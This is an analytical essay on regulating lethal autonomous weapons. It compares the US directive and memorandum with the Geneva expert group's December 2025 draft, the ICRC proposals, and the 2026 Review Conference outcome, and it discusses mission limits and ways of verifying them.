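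The memorandum could lead to looser or tighter rules. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which nobody can do while a vehicle is out of contact. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out missions without contact, where limits in the order matter most, unless the Pentagon accepts limits set before launch as a substitute.

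The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without official approval, disable or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. A supplier would then need approval for an update like DJI's, which changed its geofence from a barrier to a warning.

The same provision reduces suppliers' power to set their own limits. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

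Analysts disagree about how much the directive should change. Just Security recommends tighter definitions but no general rewrite. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of a weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive would then cover more of the steps that lead to an attack, including those far from the missile or drone.

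### The December 2025 draft

In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "elements of an instrument" that might become a treaty or a voluntary declaration. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the final session that this was the group's task, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 separates bans from recommendations. It bans attacks on civilians, weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of armed conflict, and any weapon use whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as that law requires. These bans mostly restate existing law.

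The limits on missions would add more to existing law, but they are weaker because they appear under the word "should":

| Clause | What states should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Limit the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements | How far |
| 7C | Prevent the weapon from changing its mission parameters significantly without a person | What counts as significant |
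| 7D | Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself | Which of the two |
| 7E | Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects" | Whether an object's current use can make it military |

Clause 7C would apply to software that repairs orders in flight. It expressly includes changes that the weapon makes through machine learning during the mission. Extending a firing deadline by even 20 minutes should count as a significant change if civilians are due to arrive.

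Clause 7D joins its two methods with "and/or", so a state could meet the recommendation with a switch that works only by radio. Jamming would then leave the weapon active. Any vehicle that may lose contact needs both methods.

The draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates spent part of the September 2025 session debating what it means. The US directive has a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase makes clear whether approving a list of radar models the night before is enough.

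### Agreement in September, delay in November

The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after negotiations that ran into the night. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed the consensus as a sign that diplomacy could still produce shared results. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day.

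The December draft is not a reliable substitute for the adopted text. According to the draft, no part of it had consensus until all of it did. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair was already presenting changes to the draft in January, and the group met twice more after that. Any of the four clauses may have been strengthened, weakened or removed.

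Just before the last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It evidently did not think the draft under discussion contained either. It also urged states to keep the elements already in the draft.

In November, the convention's Review Conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, according to JURIST. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it diluted.

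The convention works by consensus, so a single party could block a stronger outcome even if the other 127 supported it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its membership.

During the conference, the campaign raised its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

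### The arguments for each position

The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans. The main argument for this is that the Pentagon can revise its own directive every year as the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty can take a decade. In its memorandum, the White House also accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and a treaty would restrain mainly the countries that obey it. But a government can loosen its own rules just as quickly, and one country's directive doesn't protect anyone from another country's weapons.

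Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections. The first argument is partly right, since the December draft affirms that this law fully applies. A commander who sends a drone to attack everything in a busy harbour is already breaking it. But the law doesn't specify how long a drone may search, or how old the photographs may be, before a commander no longer knows enough to judge the attack.

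Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. They and most other participants argued that the existing laws of war were not written for targeting decisions by machines. A shared rule would also give governments more reason to accept time limits, since a country that lets its munitions circle for only 30 minutes gives up an advantage if its enemy's can circle for nine hours.

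These states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the consensus rule, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty. An agreement on autonomous weapons without them could still create pressure and a common standard, but it would not bind two of the countries with the most advanced weapons. If the talks stay in the convention, both countries remain part of them, but either can block the result.

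The ICRC wants binding limits as well as its two additions, and it regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It argues for the additions because a sensor may not detect that a soldier has surrendered or become too badly wounded to fight. Unlike a radar, a soldier gains legal protection as soon as either happens.

Stop Killer Robots objects that the conference delayed bans on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign also objects to these weapons on moral grounds, arguing that a machine that kills people because they match a profile treats them as data, which it calls "digital dehumanisation". Better sensors would weaken the ICRC's practical argument but not this moral one.

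### Whether limits are enough

States disagree about whether to adopt a treaty and, more fundamentally, about whether any limits could make a weapon that seeks out and attacks people acceptable. Settling the first question would not settle the second, because a binding protocol could contain only limits and a voluntary declaration could reject some weapons completely.

Suppose a small drone may attack armed fighters once, within one square kilometre and a ten-minute period. Under the US directive, senior officials would have to review the drone, because the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment, but they could approve it. The December draft recommends using such weapons only against military objects, which would discourage the use of this drone but not ban it. Under the ICRC's proposal, the drone would be illegal no matter how small its permitted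 area.

Limits reduce the harm from mistakes but don't lower the error rate. Suppose one in five of the people an armed unmanned vehicle identifies as fighters is a civilian or is trying to surrender. If the vehicle may attack ten times, it will wrongly attack two people on average. If it may attack only once, the average falls to 0.2, but that attack still has a one in five chance of being wrong. A weapon that looks for the signal of one radar model could have a far lower error rate, so the same limits might be enough for it.

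Opponents of a ban can reply that artillery kills soldiers without identifying any of them, and that a drone able to recognise a raised hand would spare people whom a shell would kill. This argument would be strong if realistic trials had shown that a drone could do this. Even if such weapons were held back until then, the moral objection would remain, because trials cannot settle it.

A ban would also need a clear boundary, because a missile that looks for tanks kills their crews too. The ICRC's word "directly" sets that boundary by what the weapon searches for. This alone would leave a loophole, since a designer could program a drone to look for motorcycles and call the rider incidental. The ICRC's second proposal closes the loophole by limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. A motorcycle wouldn't qualify, because it becomes a military objective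 only through its use.

This combination seems the most workable proposal under discussion. It would allow the uses forces already rely on autonomous weapons for, such as stopping missiles and attacking radars, and rule out those where a mistake is most likely. Its military disadvantage is that many armies move in ordinary trucks and pickups, which an autonomous weapon could not attack unless a person selected them.

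### The radar-hunting drone under both texts

Under the US directive, the radar-hunting drone's status depends more on its design than on its mission order. If the drone can fire only at a target that an officer has selected, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If it also has a mode in which it attacks by itself, it needs the review even when the order requires approval for every shot.

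Listing radar models doesn't count as selecting targets. Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation of tanks can be a "specific target group", but a model of tank cannot. The Geneva draft likewise covers weapons whose target parameters a person has set.

The order that gives advance approval in open fields therefore falls under both texts:

| Restriction in the order | 2023 directive | December 2025 draft |
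|---|---|---|
| Stay in the district | Required, at the size the commander intends | Recommended, without a size |
| No firing after 06:00 | Required, as the commander intends | Recommended, without a duration |
| Attack only two radar models | No specific rule, but reviewers consider risks to non-targets | Recommended |
| Ask before firing near buildings | Depends on what level of human judgement is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "context-appropriate" |
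| Go home if the position may be wrong by more than 50 metres | No specific rule, but tests must include enemy countermeasures | No specific rule |
| Maximum number of attacks | No specific rule | Recommended, but missing from the order |

The planner would have to add the last restriction, a limit on the number of attacks, to follow the draft, and it is a good idea in any case. If the staff believes that there are two radars in the district, a third detection may be a decoy or a mistake. With a limit of two attacks, the drone would have to report the third detection instead of firing at it. The number of missiles on board also limits the number of attacks, but it isn't chosen for that purpose.

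The order would satisfy both texts even with much looser limits. A planner could replace the district with a whole province, and 06:00 with "three days from now", and the order would still have an area limit and a time limit.

### Checking another country's limits

Inspectors can't see a geofence the way they can count missiles, because a geofence is software. Two identical drones may carry orders that differ in a single line, and an update can change that line overnight. A ban on targeting people is also hard to verify, because the target profile is software too.

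The December draft does not create inspectors. It encourages states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy. A state is to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms. The US directive relies on US officials to check the country's weapons, and the Pentagon has been unwilling to say which weapons they have checked.

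Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. An inspector who examines a captured munition can measure its battery or fuel tank and calculate its maximum range. Testing a sample from the factory would show whether the self-destruct mechanism works, as with mines. This favours building a short range into the hardware where the mission allows it, since other countries have little reason to trust a promise about software.

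States could also let investigators check orders after an incident without revealing them beforehand. Before launch, a navy would deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the order with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the order file, and nobody can practically reconstruct the order from it. If the vehicle later hit a hospital, the navy could release the order, and investigators could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. Each deposit would have to name the vehicle and the launch time. Otherwise, a dishonest navy could deposit ten orders and release the strictest.

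This would prove what the order required, but not whether the vehicle obeyed it. To check that, investigators would also need the vehicle's log, which an enemy may have destroyed or the navy may refuse to release. The fingerprint would still make it much harder to invent a no-fire area after the attack.

### Why there are no numbers

Protocol II on mines could set a failure rate because a mine's timer is about as reliable in one place as another, apart from the effects of heat, cold and sand. The harm from an autonomous weapon depends far more on who is nearby. An area of one square kilometre is unsafe in a city, though a hundred may be safe in an empty desert, so a single maximum would be either too strict for states to accept or too loose to protect people in cities.

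A published limit could also help the enemy, because radar crews would know how long to keep their radars off. In Geneva, any numerical limit would need the agreement of every party, including those whose weapons exceed it.

The 2023 directive does assign the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects that work to help determine how safe a weapon has to be before officials approve it. The directive doesn't contain the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge whether they are strict.

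States could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring each order to set its own numerical limits. The commander would have to enter the area, the duration, the maximum number of attacks and the maximum age of the last observation. A commander could still enter a duration of nine hours, but would have to give a written reason for it, as for every other figure. The figures could stay secret until an investigation. Before launch, software could reject any order with an empty field.
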